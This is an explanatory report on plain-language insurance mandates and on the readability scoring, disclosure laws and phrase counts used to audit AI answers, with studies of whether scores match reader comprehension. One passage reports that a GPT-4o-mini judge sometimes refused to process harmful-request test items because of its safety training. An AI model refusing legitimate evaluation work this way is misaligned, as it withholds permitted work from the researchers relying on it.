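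The termite result is also weak because the two law professors on the team who wrote the scenarios changed the correct answer. They first judged that the policy covered the hidden damage, because one part of the clause covers collapse from insect damage that nobody knew about. They reversed the answer after responses from several AI models led them to a later part, under which the policy pays for a deck only if a collapsing building brings it down. A January 2025 draft, which Bach and colleagues reprint, still uses the original answer. In that version, reading the clause raises accuracy from 40% to 70%, so most people who read it agreed with the professors' first reading. Schwarcz and colleagues reasonably treat their mistake as another example of partial reading, but it is hard to keep calling such a clause unambiguous. Without that scenario, reading the clause reduced accuracy in two cases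 out of six.

The wording of these clauses matters even though most people don't read a policy when they buy it, because state laws typically require an insurer that denies a claim to quote the policy language it relies on. A homeowner whose house has burned and whose denial letter quotes the earthquake clause is in almost the same position as the people in the experiment, and only 37% of them realised that the policy covered the fire.

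Real policies spread the reversals over many more pages. In the 91-page California policy that Bach and colleagues describe, the main policy begins on page 15 and takes up only 30 pages. The rest is forms and amendments, some of which date from 2008. A statement that the policy excludes flood damage is on the last page. In the Ohio policy, new text on page 51 replaces a page 15 provision on guaranteed replacement cost, without a page reference. A commentator in Insurance Journal, a trade magazine, complains of phrases like "as provided in A.2.a.III above" and doubts that the readability rules have made policies any more readable. A Wisconsin rule requires insurers to keep cross-references between sections to a minimum, but a Flesch score doesn't measure whether they do.

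### Whether simpler wording is enough

Experiments are mixed on whether properly simplified contracts would do better than the HO3, which is arguably not a simple document. Schwarcz and colleagues report that when Omri Ben-Shahar and Adam Chilton tested privacy notices in 2016, simplifying them according to recognised best practices made no significant difference to what consumers understood. This is discouraging because best practice in disclosure goes well beyond shortening words and sentences.

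Schwarcz and colleagues also review studies with more encouraging results. In 1994, Michael Masson and Mary Anne Waldron gave students and clerical staff excerpts from a mortgage, a bank loan and other contracts. People answered about half the questions correctly from the original wording and at best about two-thirds from a simplified version. Ben-Shahar himself, with Lior Strahilevitz, found that clearer wording in three contracts, including a homeowners' policy, shifted people's answers in the intended direction, though often by less than they had expected. More recent experiments by Eric Martínez and others suggest that the difficulty comes more from the drafting, especially clauses embedded in the middle of other clauses, than from the legal ideas. Even lawyers understood and remembered simplified contracts better than the originals, and they considered the simplified ones just as enforceable.

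Good redrafting therefore tends to make contracts easier to understand, as it did with jury instructions, although readers may still get a third or more of the answers wrong. The writers who achieved these gains were trying to be clear and could move, cut or explain things as they saw fit, which is different from raising a readability score to 45.

A more readable policy can also change what people expect without making them better able to use it. Willem van Boom and others gave people one of two versions of a car insurance policy that excluded reckless driving. Those who read the more readable version expected a larger payment, but when the insurer refused to pay, they were no more likely to contest the decision than those who read the harder one.

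There is some evidence that contracts are more readable than critics suppose. In a large computer analysis published in 2024, the law professor Yonathan Arbel combined existing readability measures into one and compared several kinds of text. By that measure, consumer contracts were about as readable on average as magazine articles and online news, according to Hoffman's summary in *Consumer Contracts are Fairly Readable, Suprisingly Sloppy, and Sometimes Irrelevant*. Arbel also traced the common claim that Americans can't read beyond an eighth-grade level and called it an unsubstantiated myth.

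This seems to conflict with earlier studies that placed consumer contracts at a college reading level, but the two findings may be compatible, because much journalism also scores as fairly hard. Flesch's average for *Time*, 52, is above the minimum in nearly every insurance law, and a score ten points lower would still pass in New Hampshire. If a typical contract scores like a magazine, then contracts largely meet the scores of 40 or 45 that legislators wanted, whether or not their laws were the cause.

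But Arbel's result is about readability scores, while the homeowners' experiments tested what people understood. Contracts and magazine articles can have the same average sentence and word length and still make very different demands on readers. The last line of a contract can cancel what the first line granted, which rarely happens in a magazine article, so a reader who skims an article loses little. The measures Arbel combined also tend to use similar features, so pooling them doesn't remove the weakness they share. His finding still helps correct the idea that contracts are hard because ordinary people can't cope with the vocabulary.

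### The case that the laws removed the worst drafting

Defenders of the mandates can concede all of this and still argue that the old policies were much worse. In May 1973, Pennsylvania's insurance commissioner, Herbert Denenberg, rejected a policy with a 120-word sentence. A sentence that long scores about zero even if every word has one syllable. Denenberg found that homeowners' policies scored zero or less, and reasoned that if a lawyer with a doctorate in insurance couldn't understand them, millions of policyholders couldn't either.

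The Michigan Bar Journal's 1985 article prints an old insuring agreement, the clause in which the insurer promises to provide cover, that is well over 200 words long. The new one has 23. It begins "We will provide the insurance described in this policy" and adds only that the customer must pay the premium and comply with the policy's terms. The new clause is clearly better, but by an ordinary syllable count it scores 32.7 and would fail New York's test if it stood alone. A company that cared only about the score could have raised it by adding semicolons to the old clause.

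A formula is also most reliable in extreme cases like these, and even Duffy and U'Ren allowed that aiming for a better score can help with very difficult texts. A minimum score of 45 discourages 120-word sentences, because the drafter has to compensate for each one elsewhere in the policy.

Britain offers a rough comparison, since it has no general requirement for insurance policies to reach a readability score. The researchers who wrote in The Conversation had examined a set of British policies that would not have met the thresholds in the American laws, as one would expect if those laws had raised scores in the United States. Browne Jacobson, a law firm that worked on a study of insurance policies with the University of Nottingham, reports that policyholders understood between 32% and 66% of the wording when they had to apply it to real-life scenarios. The Americans who read the HO3 excerpts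 got between 20% and 72% right. The policies, questions and people all differed, so these figures can't be used to rank the two countries, but they provide no evidence that Americans understand their policies better.

John Aloysius Cogan Jr., the Rhode Island official who told the NAIC that most states' standards were too lax, makes a more ambitious case for the mandates in *Readability, Contracts of Recurring Use*. He argues that courts protect policyholders only after a dispute begins, by interpreting ambiguous wording in their favour, and that people who don't understand their cover can't know when an insurer has wrongly refused to pay. He would therefore have states approve health policies only if they meet an eighth-grade standard. His argument for making policies clear before a dispute is convincing. It is less certain that a lower grade level would make them clear, since a two-sentence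 earthquake clause can score 82.5 and still mislead a hurried reader.

There are signs that insurance policies remained hard to understand after the mandates. At the same NAIC hearing in 2010, Maryland's acting insurance commissioner, Elizabeth Sammis, admitted that her own staff had trouble deciphering the water-damage provisions in homeowners' policies. Colorado's insurance division had received 800 calls in 2008 from consumers who couldn't understand their policies. These complaints don't show that the laws failed, because there may have been more before the laws took effect, and nobody offered figures for comparison.

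### The missing comparison

To find out whether the mandates made policies clearer, researchers would have to test readers on policies from before and after. One group could read a homeowners' policy from 1970, a second its successor from the 1980s, and a third neither, and all three would answer the same questions about what the policy covers. Schwarcz and colleagues' method would suit this well. Many of the old forms are public, so the experiment is still possible.

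*Readability in Insurance* (Collier, 1985) is the closest published comparison. Its subtitle describes an analysis of the comprehension of new policies, but the tests described in its abstract are Reading Ease and the Fog Index, another formula based on sentence length and long words. Comparing old and new policies on these formulas can show that scores improved, but not that readers understood the policies better, since a drafter who wrote to the formula would also score well.

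Even if a proper reader test showed that documents had become clearer, the laws might not be the cause. According to the Michigan Bar Journal's 1985 article, insurers had already decided to simplify their consumer policies when regulators took up the idea. Pennsylvania issued its regulation in 1975, and the industry then sped up work on its new homeowners' and car policies. Metropolitan's 1960 rewrite also suggests that simplification began before the mandates. The mandates probably hastened this change and may have pushed companies that would otherwise have done nothing, but it is impossible to say by how much.

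Researchers would normally deal with this by comparing states that passed a law with states that didn't, but national templates make that difficult. When State Farm introduced its new policy everywhere in 1979, customers received the same text whether or not their state had a law, so comparing the two groups of states would show no difference even if the laws had caused the whole improvement.

State Farm also used the rewriting to revise its contracts and make other necessary changes, so a 1980 policy may have been easier to understand partly because it covered different things. The rewriting also caused problems that a readability score doesn't measure. The company could no longer rely on the court decisions that had settled what the old phrases meant. Customers and lawyers raised significant new questions about cover, some caused by the plain English itself, and the company found it harder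 to repair the contract afterwards. An assistant vice president complained that courts did not read the new policy as meaning what it plainly said. The Automobile Club, by contrast, reported very good results when the meaning of its policy came up in court.

Readers' understanding before the mandates is almost as poorly documented. Warren Mueller's 1970 study of leases is one of the few from that time. About 70% of the tenants he surveyed thought most of their lease terms were fairly easy to understand, but only about half could answer simple questions about specific terms.

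## Which surface features of AI outputs are being scored now?

A state can require a minimum readability score for an insurance policy because the policy is a fixed document that thousands of people receive. A chatbot writes a new text for every question, and nobody can recruit readers to test each one, so people who audit its answers tend to look for features that software can count.

Health researchers run readability formulas on AI answers and use the scores as a proxy for whether patients will understand the answers. Legislators require or forbid certain wording as a proxy for whether users know they are dealing with a machine and not a doctor. Developers and researchers also count refusal phrases, hedges and citations as proxies for whether the model declined a harmful request, admitted uncertainty or relied on evidence.

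### Readability scores for health answers

*Quantifying Readability in Chatbot-Generated Medical Texts Using Classical Linguistic Indices* (2026), a review, found 140 studies from 2023 to 2025 that scored chatbots' health texts. They covered 21 chatbots and 14 formulas. The Flesch-Kincaid Grade Level appeared 117 times and Flesch Reading Ease 94 times. Most answers were at a secondary school or early college level, above the eighth-grade limit that the review treats as recommended for patients. Two DeepSeek models did better. The reviewers did not pool the results, partly because the studies prompted the chatbots in very different ways and often did not report how.

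The reviewers searched for studies that used these formulas, so their count doesn't show how common the practice is in health research. *Applications, Challenges, and Future Directions of Large Language Models*, a wider review of 96 health communication studies, found that researchers mostly used rating scales, questionnaires and scoring systems of their own, and few objective measures such as readability formulas.

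*Large Language Models for Generating Patient Education Materials* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), a newer review, found similar scores in 30 studies in which models wrote new leaflets for patients. The studies used 12 readability tools, so Li and colleagues took the best grade that any model achieved on any tool for each set of leaflets. Even on that generous basis, only three of 37 sets reached the sixth-grade level that the US National Institutes of Health recommends. On the worst grades, 25 sets were at college level or above. Researchers and clinicians assessed the leaflets, and no study reported involving patients. The studies that gave dates had collected their texts between October 2023 and May 2025, so the results are weak evidence about the models that people use now.

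Researchers often turn the recommendation that health texts be written at a sixth-grade level into a pass mark. *Evaluating the accuracy, reliability, and readability of AI chatbots*, a 2026 study of answers about postnatal depression, counted an answer as adequately readable if it scored at least 80 on Reading Ease and no higher than grade 6 on each of five other formulas. A text that scored 79 on Reading Ease would fail this test but easily clear the minimum of 40 to 50 that most states set for insurance policies. Unlike the sixth-grade recommendation, the insurance minimum is legally binding.

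The pass mark also makes sense only for its intended readers. *Evaluation of large language models for ICI-related liver injury* applied the same sixth-grade limits to four chatbots' answers about liver damage from a type of cancer immunotherapy. Median Reading Ease scores ran from −4.4 for ChatGPT to 11.3 for Perplexity. But most of the questions were ones a specialist would ask, and specialists don't need answers at a sixth-grade level. As the study acknowledges, the scores bear only on whether a doctor could hand the answers directly to patients.

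A score also depends heavily on the prompt. In *Comparing the Readability and Content Quality of Online Patient Education Materials*, ChatGPT's answers about breast cancer surgery had a median grade of 10.0 by default and 5.8 when the researchers told it to write for a sixth-grader. Median Reading Ease rose from 42.9 to 74.3. So a study that reports "ChatGPT writes at a tenth-grade level" has measured the model's default style, which one sentence in the prompt can change. The two parts of the usual pass mark are also inconsistent, since a text with the simplified answers' median scores would meet the grade limit of 6 but miss the Reading Ease minimum of 80.

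### How the same answer gets different scores

Chatbots often use bullet points, but readability formulas have no rule for scoring them. *Evaluation of Five Large Language Models for Parental Education in Pediatric Anesthesia* removed tables, bullet points and citations before scoring. *Evaluating readability of AI-generated pediatric dental education materials* scored each answer as the chatbot had formatted it, with headings, lists and line breaks intact and no added punctuation. Both choices are defensible, but the two studies' scores aren't comparable.

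How software splits a list into sentences can change the score a great deal. Suppose a chatbot writes "Call the clinic if you notice any of these signs" and then lists four: fever or chills, redness around the wound, bleeding that does not stop, and trouble breathing. The answer has 24 words and 33 syllables. If the software reads it as one sentence, the answer scores 66 on Reading Ease and grade 10.0. If the software treats each line as a sentence, the answer scores 86 and grade 2.5. Only the second result passes the sixth-grade rule. New York's legislators avoided some of this ambiguity by specifying whether a semicolon ends a sentence.

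Some researchers have applied the formulas to other languages. *Decoupled quality and readability in skin cancer education from large language models* ran seven English formulas on untranslated Mandarin answers. The stated purpose was mainly to compare models, not to assign a school grade. Even the comparison may be unreliable, because written Chinese doesn't put spaces between words, and a tool built for English may not be able to find the words it is supposed to count.

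Even with English text and careful counting, two formulas can rank the same writers in opposite orders. In *Making Knowledge Accessible*, Githinji, Melliou and colleagues (2025) used two open models, Mistral-Small 3 and Qwen 2.5, to rewrite biomedical abstracts in plain language, sentence by sentence. They compared the results with versions that human experts had written for a public collection of 750 abstracts. The scores below are US school grades, so lower means easier.

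| Who simplified the text | Words per sentence | Flesch-Kincaid | Dale-Chall | Gunning Fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 23.4 | 12.70 | 9.40 | 12.95 |
| Mistral | 20.5 | 11.81 | 12.30 | 14.05 |
| Qwen | 20.2 | 11.45 | 12.39 | 13.50 |

The models did better than the experts on four of the six formulas in the study, including Flesch-Kincaid, where they led by about a grade. The experts did better on Gunning Fog and on Dale-Chall, where they led by about three grades.

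The models scored better than the experts on Flesch-Kincaid almost entirely because their sentences were shorter. The formula adds 0.39 of a grade for each extra word per sentence, and the experts' sentences were about three words longer, which adds 1.1 to 1.2 grades. The models scored 0.9 and 1.25 grades lower, so their words were about as long as the experts'.

The Dale-Chall formula uses a list of 3,000 words that American fourth-graders know. The grade is 0.1579 times the percentage of words not on the list, plus 0.0496 times the average sentence length, plus 3.64 if more than 5% of the words are off the list. The grade therefore depends mostly on word familiarity, and the result suggests that the experts replaced more of the jargon.

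One problem with that reading is that Githinji and colleagues also report that difficult words made up 60.55% of the experts' texts and only about half of the models'. If 60.55% of the experts' words had been off the formula's word list, their Dale-Chall grade would have been about 14.4 instead of 9.40. The figure may be the number of difficult words in each text rather than a percentage. That number would tend to be higher for the experts because their versions were 9% longer than the original abstracts, while the models' were 15 to 17% shorter.

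That difference in length may matter more than any of the scores, since explaining a term usually takes more words than deleting it. The models score better on Flesch-Kincaid and the experts on Dale-Chall, so an auditor could favor either side by choosing between two established formulas. Counting how many formulas favor each side doesn't resolve the disagreement, because most of them rely on the same features, sentence length and some measure of word length.

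### StabilityBench's combined figure

Kondrup, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *StabilityBench*, built a benchmark that tests whether models change their answers when a user adds something that shouldn't matter, such as "Are you sure?" or a hint about their first language. They tracked the readability of the answers too, to catch changes in style that might make them less accessible, and combined three measures into one figure:

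- Length score = 1 − (words ÷ 1,000), with a minimum of 0
- Reading Ease score = Reading Ease ÷ 100, kept between 0 and 1
- Grade score = 1 − (Flesch-Kincaid grade ÷ 12), with a minimum of 0

The readability figure is the average of the three scores. The 100-word passage from the opening section, with a Reading Ease of 59.6 and a grade of 9.9, gets 0.90 for length, 0.60 for Reading Ease and 0.17 for grade, so its readability figure is 0.56.

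| Text | Length score | Reading Ease score | Grade score | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 100-word passage | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.17 | 0.56 |
| The same words, each sentence cut in two | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| 600 words in the same style | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| "I can't help with that." | 0.995 | 1.00 | 1.15 | 1.05 |

Two of the three parts are Flesch scores, so sentence length is counted twice. The third part is a length penalty, which doesn't measure how hard the text is to read. It deducts 0.001 for every word, starting with the first, although Kondrup and colleagues describe it as a soft penalty on very long answers that leaves shorter ones alone. They also say that the combined score lies between 0 and 1, but the grade score has no upper limit, so a text below grade 0 can push the combined score above 1. The five-word refusal in the last row does this, and it would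 probably outscore any useful explanation of a medical condition.

Kondrup and colleagues tested models from the GPT-5, Gemini and Mistral families on two sets of mathematics problems, a set of health questions and a set of harmful requests. More readable answers tended to be more accurate in mathematics but less accurate on the health questions and harmful requests. Kondrup and colleagues present these as correlations that need further work. Length may explain part of the health pattern. Another model marked those answers against a rubric, and a longer answer has more chances to meet the rubric's criteria, but every extra word lowers its readability score.

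### What the law requires AI to say

American states have begun to regulate the wording that surrounds AI outputs. California has several such laws, which differ in how much they leave to judgement.

The oldest covers messages from doctors and hospitals. Under AGORA's *California Assembly Bill 3030* (2024), a copy of the law in a database of AI policy documents, a health facility, clinic or doctor's office that uses generative AI to write to patients about their health must include a disclaimer that AI generated the message. The law fixes where it goes:

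- at the start of a letter or email
- on display throughout an online chat or a video
- aloud at the beginning and end of an audio message

The message must also include "clear instructions" for reaching a human. These duties don't apply to appointment reminders, bills, or any message that a licensed provider has read and reviewed. The California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026) still listed them as existing law in August 2026.

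The law doesn't prescribe the disclaimer's wording. "This message was generated by artificial intelligence" would presumably comply, although its Reading Ease score is about −6, the same as Flesch's figure for the US tax code. "A computer wrote this message" scores 66. The first is probably still the better disclaimer, because most patients have heard of artificial intelligence, and the second could also describe a form letter, which computers have been producing for decades.

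California already made it a crime for unlicensed people to use certain titles, letters and phrases that suggest they are licensed health professionals. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 489* (2025) extends those bans to anyone who develops or deploys an AI system that uses such terms in its advertising or functions. It also prohibits any term or phrase implying that an AI system's advice comes from a licensed human, and counts each use as a separate violation. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the California Board of Psychology's *Legislative Advisory*.

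The law counts separate violations, but a word search would get some cases wrong. A search for "doctor" would flag a chatbot that answers "I am not a doctor", which implies nothing false, and miss one that says "In my twenty years of treating patients", which uses no title but clearly implies that the chatbot is a person with a licence. The legal test is what the wording "indicates or implies", so somebody has to interpret it.

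The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) regulates companion chatbots, which people use for company and emotional support. If a reasonable person would be misled into thinking they were talking to a human, section 22602 of the California Business and Professions Code requires a "clear and conspicuous notification" that the chatbot is artificial. Operators must always disclose this to users they know are minors. A California Legislature analysis of the bill also describes a requirement for reminders, at least every three hours in a continuing conversation, to take a break. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* notes that operators must also warn that companion chatbots may not be suitable for minors, and that individuals can sue for at least $1,000.

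California's rules for minors may now go further. On 10 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed 13 bills to protect children online, including one that limits teenagers' interactions with chatbots, according to CalMatters' *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (2026).

The law firm ZwillGen notes that Colorado, Utah, Maine and the European Union have notice requirements similar to the one in Senate Bill 243. In the EU, the duty comes from Article 50 of the 2024 AI Act. Providers of AI systems that interact directly with people must design them so that users learn they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious from the context. The information must be "clear and distinguishable" and must be given by the first interaction. Under the Act as adopted, the duty applies from 2 August 2026.

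| Rule | Wording | Timing or placement | Standard of clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| California AB 3030, patient messages | Left to the provider | Fixed for each medium | "Prominently"; "clear instructions" |
| California AB 489, medical titles | Bans terms that imply a licence | None | None; the test is what the words imply |
| California SB 243, companion chatbots | Left to the operator | At least every three hours for known minors | "Clear and conspicuous" |
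| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Left to the provider | By the first interaction | "Clear and distinguishable" |

In the terms of the plain language laws, these are mostly descriptive standards with a few countable duties. A regulator can use software to check whether a disclaimer appears at the top of an email, but needs a person to judge whether it is prominent.

None of these laws sets a readability score for what an AI system writes. AI text has to meet one only when it is part of a document covered by the older rules. New York's minimum of 45 applies to a homeowners' policy whoever drafted it, so an insurer that uses a language model to write its policies still has to certify the score. If a policyholder asks the insurer's chatbot whether the policy covers a burst pipe, the minimum doesn't apply to the answer because it isn't a policy, even though it may be the only explanation of the coverage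 the policyholder ever reads.

*Quantifying Readability in Chatbot-Generated Medical Texts* suggested in January 2026 that bodies such as the World Health Organization could define acceptable readability limits for public health tools that use AI. California's next health bill, Assembly Bill 1979, sets no such limit. The bill, which was before a state Senate committee in July 2026, would place health chatbots under medical confidentiality rules and protect clinicians' independent judgement, according to the California Board of Behavioral Sciences.

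### Counting refusals, hedges and citations

Some evaluations use phrases as a quick sign of what a model did. A refusal count searches answers to dangerous requests for strings such as "I can't help with" or "I'm sorry, but". The search takes little compute and gives the same result every time. But it would record a refusal when a model apologises and then supplies the instructions anyway, and would miss a refusal when a model changes the subject.

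An evaluator can avoid this by having an LLM judge read the answer. Kondrup and colleagues did so for the harmful requests, which came from the StrongReject benchmark. But a judge can introduce errors of its own. They also asked GPT-4o-mini whether each reworded question still set the same task as the original, and it approved 100% of the health questions but only 35% of the harmful requests. Some of these failures were due to the judge's safety training rather than a fault in the questions, because it sometimes refused to process the text. When asked instead to pick out the original of each reworded request from a pool, the same judge succeeded every time.

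Hedges and disclaimers are just as easy to count and serve as a proxy for candour about uncertainty, but they also affect readability scores. *Quantifying Readability in Chatbot-Generated Medical Texts* suggests that safety training encourages models to hedge and add disclaimers, which makes their sentences longer and more complex. If so, the same words may raise a chatbot's score with a developer who rewards caution and lower it with a researcher who grades reading ease. For example, removing "although this can vary from person to person" from an answer improves its grade level but lowers its hedge count.

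Audits use citations as a proxy for reliance on evidence. *Readability and Citation Sources of ChatGPT-Generated Responses to Lymphoma-Related Health Questions* put 100 questions to GPT-5.2 in February 2026 and examined the readability and sources of its answers. The researchers stated that they were not assessing medical accuracy. Their prompt told the model to supply sources with web addresses, so the presence of a citation partly shows that the model followed the instruction. Counting citations also doesn't show whether the cited page supports the sentence beside it.

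Other checks compare an answer's content with its source. For machine translation, one method described in *Reference-free Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* extracts the people, places and things named in the original and looks for the same ones in the translation. This catches an obvious omission, such as a missing drug name, but not a missing "not". According to the survey, comparing an answer with its source does little to detect impoliteness, poor flow or repetition.

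Tone and neutrality have no obvious phrase to count, so evaluators can use LLM judges for these too. The evaluator writes the criterion into the prompt, for example "rate how even-handed this answer is from 1 to 5", and can ask for reasons as well as a score. Because the judge processes the meaning of the text, this isn't strictly a surface-feature check, but it could behave like one if the judge gives higher scores to answers that merely sound balanced, for example because they include "on the other hand".

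Researchers also use surface features simply to describe style. In *Domain Regeneration*, Ju, Blix and Williams (2025) gave open models from the Llama and Mistral families the openings of Wikipedia and news articles, or just the title of a question from a forum for simple explanations, and had them write the rest. They compared the results with the human originals on Flesch-Kincaid grade and on grammatical measures such as how deeply phrases are nested. This comparison uses the scores to gauge resemblance to human writing of the same kind, so it requires no assumptions about readers.

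On average, the models' texts had higher grade levels than the human texts for news and Wikipedia, and lower ones for the forum. In all three cases, the models' grade levels varied less, and fewer of their texts were very difficult. The share of texts that pass a grade limit depends on this spread as well as the average. If human answers averaged grade 8 but ranged from 4 to 12, a limit of grade 9 would reject many of them. A model with the same average and a narrower range could pass that limit nearly every time, but fail a limit of grade 7 nearly every time.

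## Does a good surface score mean that users understand an AI's answer?

Most studies that grade chatbots on readability report only the score. A few researchers have also given AI-written text to readers and asked them questions about it. Google ran the largest of these experiments.

### Google's experiment with simplified passages

Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load*, tested whether people understand difficult writing better after Google's language model Gemini has simplified it. They used 31 short passages on medicine, biology, law, finance, literature, and aerospace and computing. Each of the 4,563 participants read passages on one subject, and the researchers screened out anyone who had studied it. The researchers randomly assigned participants to see the originals, the simplified versions or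 both, and asked two questions about each passage, each with five possible answers.

People who read the originals answered 44.3% of the questions correctly, and people who read the simplified versions answered 48.2%. The 3.9-point gain is unlikely to be due to chance, and it persisted when people could not look back at the passage. But simplification eliminated only about one in 14 wrong answers, and people who could see the simplified passage while answering still got more than half the questions wrong. The researchers suspect that paid survey-takers hurry, which would have lowered scores in every group.

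Much of the gain came from medicine, and the average gain across the other five subjects was a little under two points. Correct answers rose by 14.6 points on passages from medical research papers, 5.5 on finance, 3.8 on aerospace and computing, and 3.5 on law. Because the six groups were about the same size, the overall gain of 3.9 implies that readers of biology and literature did about two points worse, on average, with the simplified versions, though a fall that small may well be due to chance.

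People who read simplified passages were significantly more confident in their answers in five of the six subjects, including biology and literature, where their comprehension does not seem to have improved. Guidroz and colleagues conclude that higher confidence is a poor proxy for better comprehension. An audit that asked users whether an answer was clear would have recorded a success in those two subjects.

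### Better scores and fewer correct answers

*Are LLM-generated plain language summaries truly understandable?* (Guo, Sohn and colleagues, 2025) compares summaries by GPT-4 with summaries by people. The researchers recruited 150 readers without medical training through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and used 50 abstracts of biomedical papers. Each abstract already had a plain language summary by a human author, and GPT-4 wrote six more from different prompts.

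All six kinds of GPT-4 summary, produced with different prompts, scored as significantly easier to read than the human-written ones on Flesch-Kincaid and two similar formulas. Readers rated both about equally simple, coherent and accurate, but they answered significantly more multiple-choice questions correctly after reading the human-written summaries. An auditor choosing by grade level would therefore have picked the GPT-4 summaries, which readers understood less well.

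The formulas also did not reliably distinguish between two kinds of human-written text: the original abstracts, which scientists write for one another, and the summaries for everyone else. Readers gave the lowest simplicity ratings to the summaries GPT-4 wrote when prompted to put simplicity first.

The experiment has weaknesses. The main comparison used 1,346 responses, but only 459 passed the researchers' stricter checks on attention and working time. Another language model, Llama 3, drafted the questions, and a summary can help only with questions it answers. When readers wrote down what they remembered, no version had a significant advantage. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that a better score shows better understanding.

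A newer model did better under different conditions. In *ReLay* (Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026), 50 people without medical training read three summaries that experts had written for Cochrane, which reviews medical evidence. For three other reviews, they asked a GPT-5.2 chatbot at least three questions, and it then wrote each of them a summary based on what they had asked. Their average comprehension score was 9.03 with the expert summaries and 9.83 with the personal ones. Twenty-seven people did better with the personal summaries and 13 did worse.

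This is the best result for AI text in any of these comparisons with human experts, but it does not isolate the effect of the writing. The personal summaries differed from the expert ones in length and style, and readers had already discussed the subject with the chatbot. Everyone also read the expert summaries first, so practice may have helped them with the personal ones.

Some studies collect ratings without testing understanding. Ágústsdóttir, Rosenberg and Baker (2025), in *ChatGPT‐4o Compared With Human Researchers in Writing Plain‐Language Summaries for Cochrane Reviews*, asked 13 assessors to judge summaries without knowing who had written them. The assessors preferred ChatGPT's summaries by a wide margin, although these had the same median Flesch score as the human-written ones, 43.

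| Study | Readers | AI text and comparison | Readability score | Readers' ratings | Comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guidroz and colleagues | 4,563 | Gemini's simplified passages against the originals | Not used as a measure | Easier, by 0.33 on a five-point scale | Up from 44.3% to 48.2% |
| Guo and colleagues | 150 | GPT-4's summaries against human ones | Better on three formulas | About the same | Significantly lower |
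| Chan and colleagues | 50 | GPT-5.2's personal summaries against experts' | Not compared | Higher on all nine questions | Up from 9.03 to 9.83 |
| Ágústsdóttir and colleagues | 13 | ChatGPT-4o's summaries against published ones | Same median | Readability 10 out of 10, against 8 | Not tested |

### Why ratings and understanding come apart

Unlike ratings of ease, questions about the content can reveal what a reader has misread without noticing. Guo and colleagues think their readers' ratings mainly reflected fluency, and GPT-4 writes very fluently.

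Ratings are somewhat related to comprehension. In the same experiment, readers who rated a summary one standard deviation higher for simplicity tended to answer about four percentage points more of the questions correctly, and those who rated it one standard deviation higher for faithfulness to the source answered about five points more correctly. Chan and colleagues found practically no correlation between ratings and comprehension, but they had only 50 readers, many of whom answered everything correctly after reading the personal summaries, so they could easily have missed a modest link. Even in the experiment that found a link, it was too weak for the ratings to show that readers understood the human summaries better.

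People's opinions of their own knowledge were an even worse guide to how well they understood. Among Guo and colleagues' readers, 53% of those who had never come across a topic got all three questions right, compared with 21% of self-described experts. The self-described experts also tended to spend less time on the task.

Preferring a text also doesn't show that a reader understood it. In *A Human-in-the-Loop Corpus for LLM-Based Simplification of Scientific Summaries* (2026), readers with a scientific or technical background compared summaries from outside their own fields with AI simplifications, and favoured the simplified version for understanding in 73 of 92 judgements. The study did not include comprehension questions.

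### Shorter sentences or more explanation?

The three questions about Google's passages with the biggest gains all concerned medical research. One passage described combined pulmonary fibrosis and emphysema, a lung disease. Simplifying the passage raised correct answers by 38 points on a question about what the disease does to the lungs.

By an ordinary syllable count, the original passage has a Reading Ease of about −1 and the simplified one about 50. Here, a large improvement in the score went with a large improvement in comprehension. But Gemini also lengthened the passage from 90 words to 115, and explained emphysema as "a disease that damages the air sacs in the lungs" and immunomodulatory factors as "substances that control the immune system".

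| Version of the passage | Words | Sentences | Reading Ease | Grade level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90 | 4 | −1 | 19.0 |
| Simplified by Gemini | 115 | 7 | 50 | 10.4 |
| Simplified, without the two definitions | 99 | 7 | 50 | 9.8 |

Deleting the two definitions would leave Reading Ease unchanged and lower the grade level by more than half a grade. A developer who judged the two simplified versions only by their scores might therefore cut the definitions.

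Plainer wording may have mattered as much as the definitions. Gemini changed "gas exchange is impaired" to say that the lungs "cannot exchange gases properly", which does improve the score. The other two passages with large gains also mixed simpler phrasing with definitions, so they don't show how much each contributed either.

The other experiments tentatively suggest that explanation matters more than simplicity. In Guo and colleagues' experiment, readers understood a summary better when they thought it contained the background they needed, and this rating predicted comprehension slightly better than their rating of its simplicity. In the experiment with personal summaries, ratings improved most for how well the text explained unfamiliar concepts.

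But extra words don't always help. Readers understood GPT-4's summaries less well than the human ones, even though GPT-4's were longer. Extra words presumably help only if they answer a question the reader has, which is hard to judge without knowing the reader.

In a separate comparison, Chan and colleagues had five models write summaries tailored to individual people, but did not test the summaries on readers. They estimated each person's reading level by running four readability formulas on health websites the person had used. Given a profile of the reader, the small open model Qwen3-4B missed that level by 2.0 grades on average, and GPT-5.2 missed it by 3.6. Yet GPT-5.2's summaries covered 56% of the questions that the readers had asked, against 40% for Qwen3-4B's. A check on reading level alone would therefore favour the model that covered fewer of the readers' questions.

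None of these studies varied sentence length and explanation independently. The Navy's experiments did test simpler words and shorter sentences separately, and the change that affected the score more helped readers less. A similar test of AI text would need one version with added definitions and long sentences, and another with short sentences and no definitions.

### Errors that improve the score

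Simplifying a text can also change what it says. The original passage on lung disease calls the condition "increasingly recognized", meaning that doctors identify it more often. Gemini wrote that it is "becoming more common", but doctors can identify a disease more often without more people having it. This error occurs in the passage with the biggest comprehension gain in the experiment, and the question people answered didn't cover it.

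Leaving out information can make an answer more dangerous, and it is likely to improve the surface score. For example, the liver disease warning could be cut from this invented painkiller instruction: "Take two tablets every four hours if you need them, but no more than eight in a day, and ask a doctor first if you have liver disease."

| Version | Words | Reading Ease | Grade level |
|---|---|---|---|
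| Complete, in one sentence | 28 | 78.7 | 9.2 |
| Without the liver warning | 18 | 94.6 | 4.5 |
| Without the liver warning or the daily limit | 10 | 95.2 | 2.5 |
| Complete, in three sentences | 28 | 97.7 | 2.0 |

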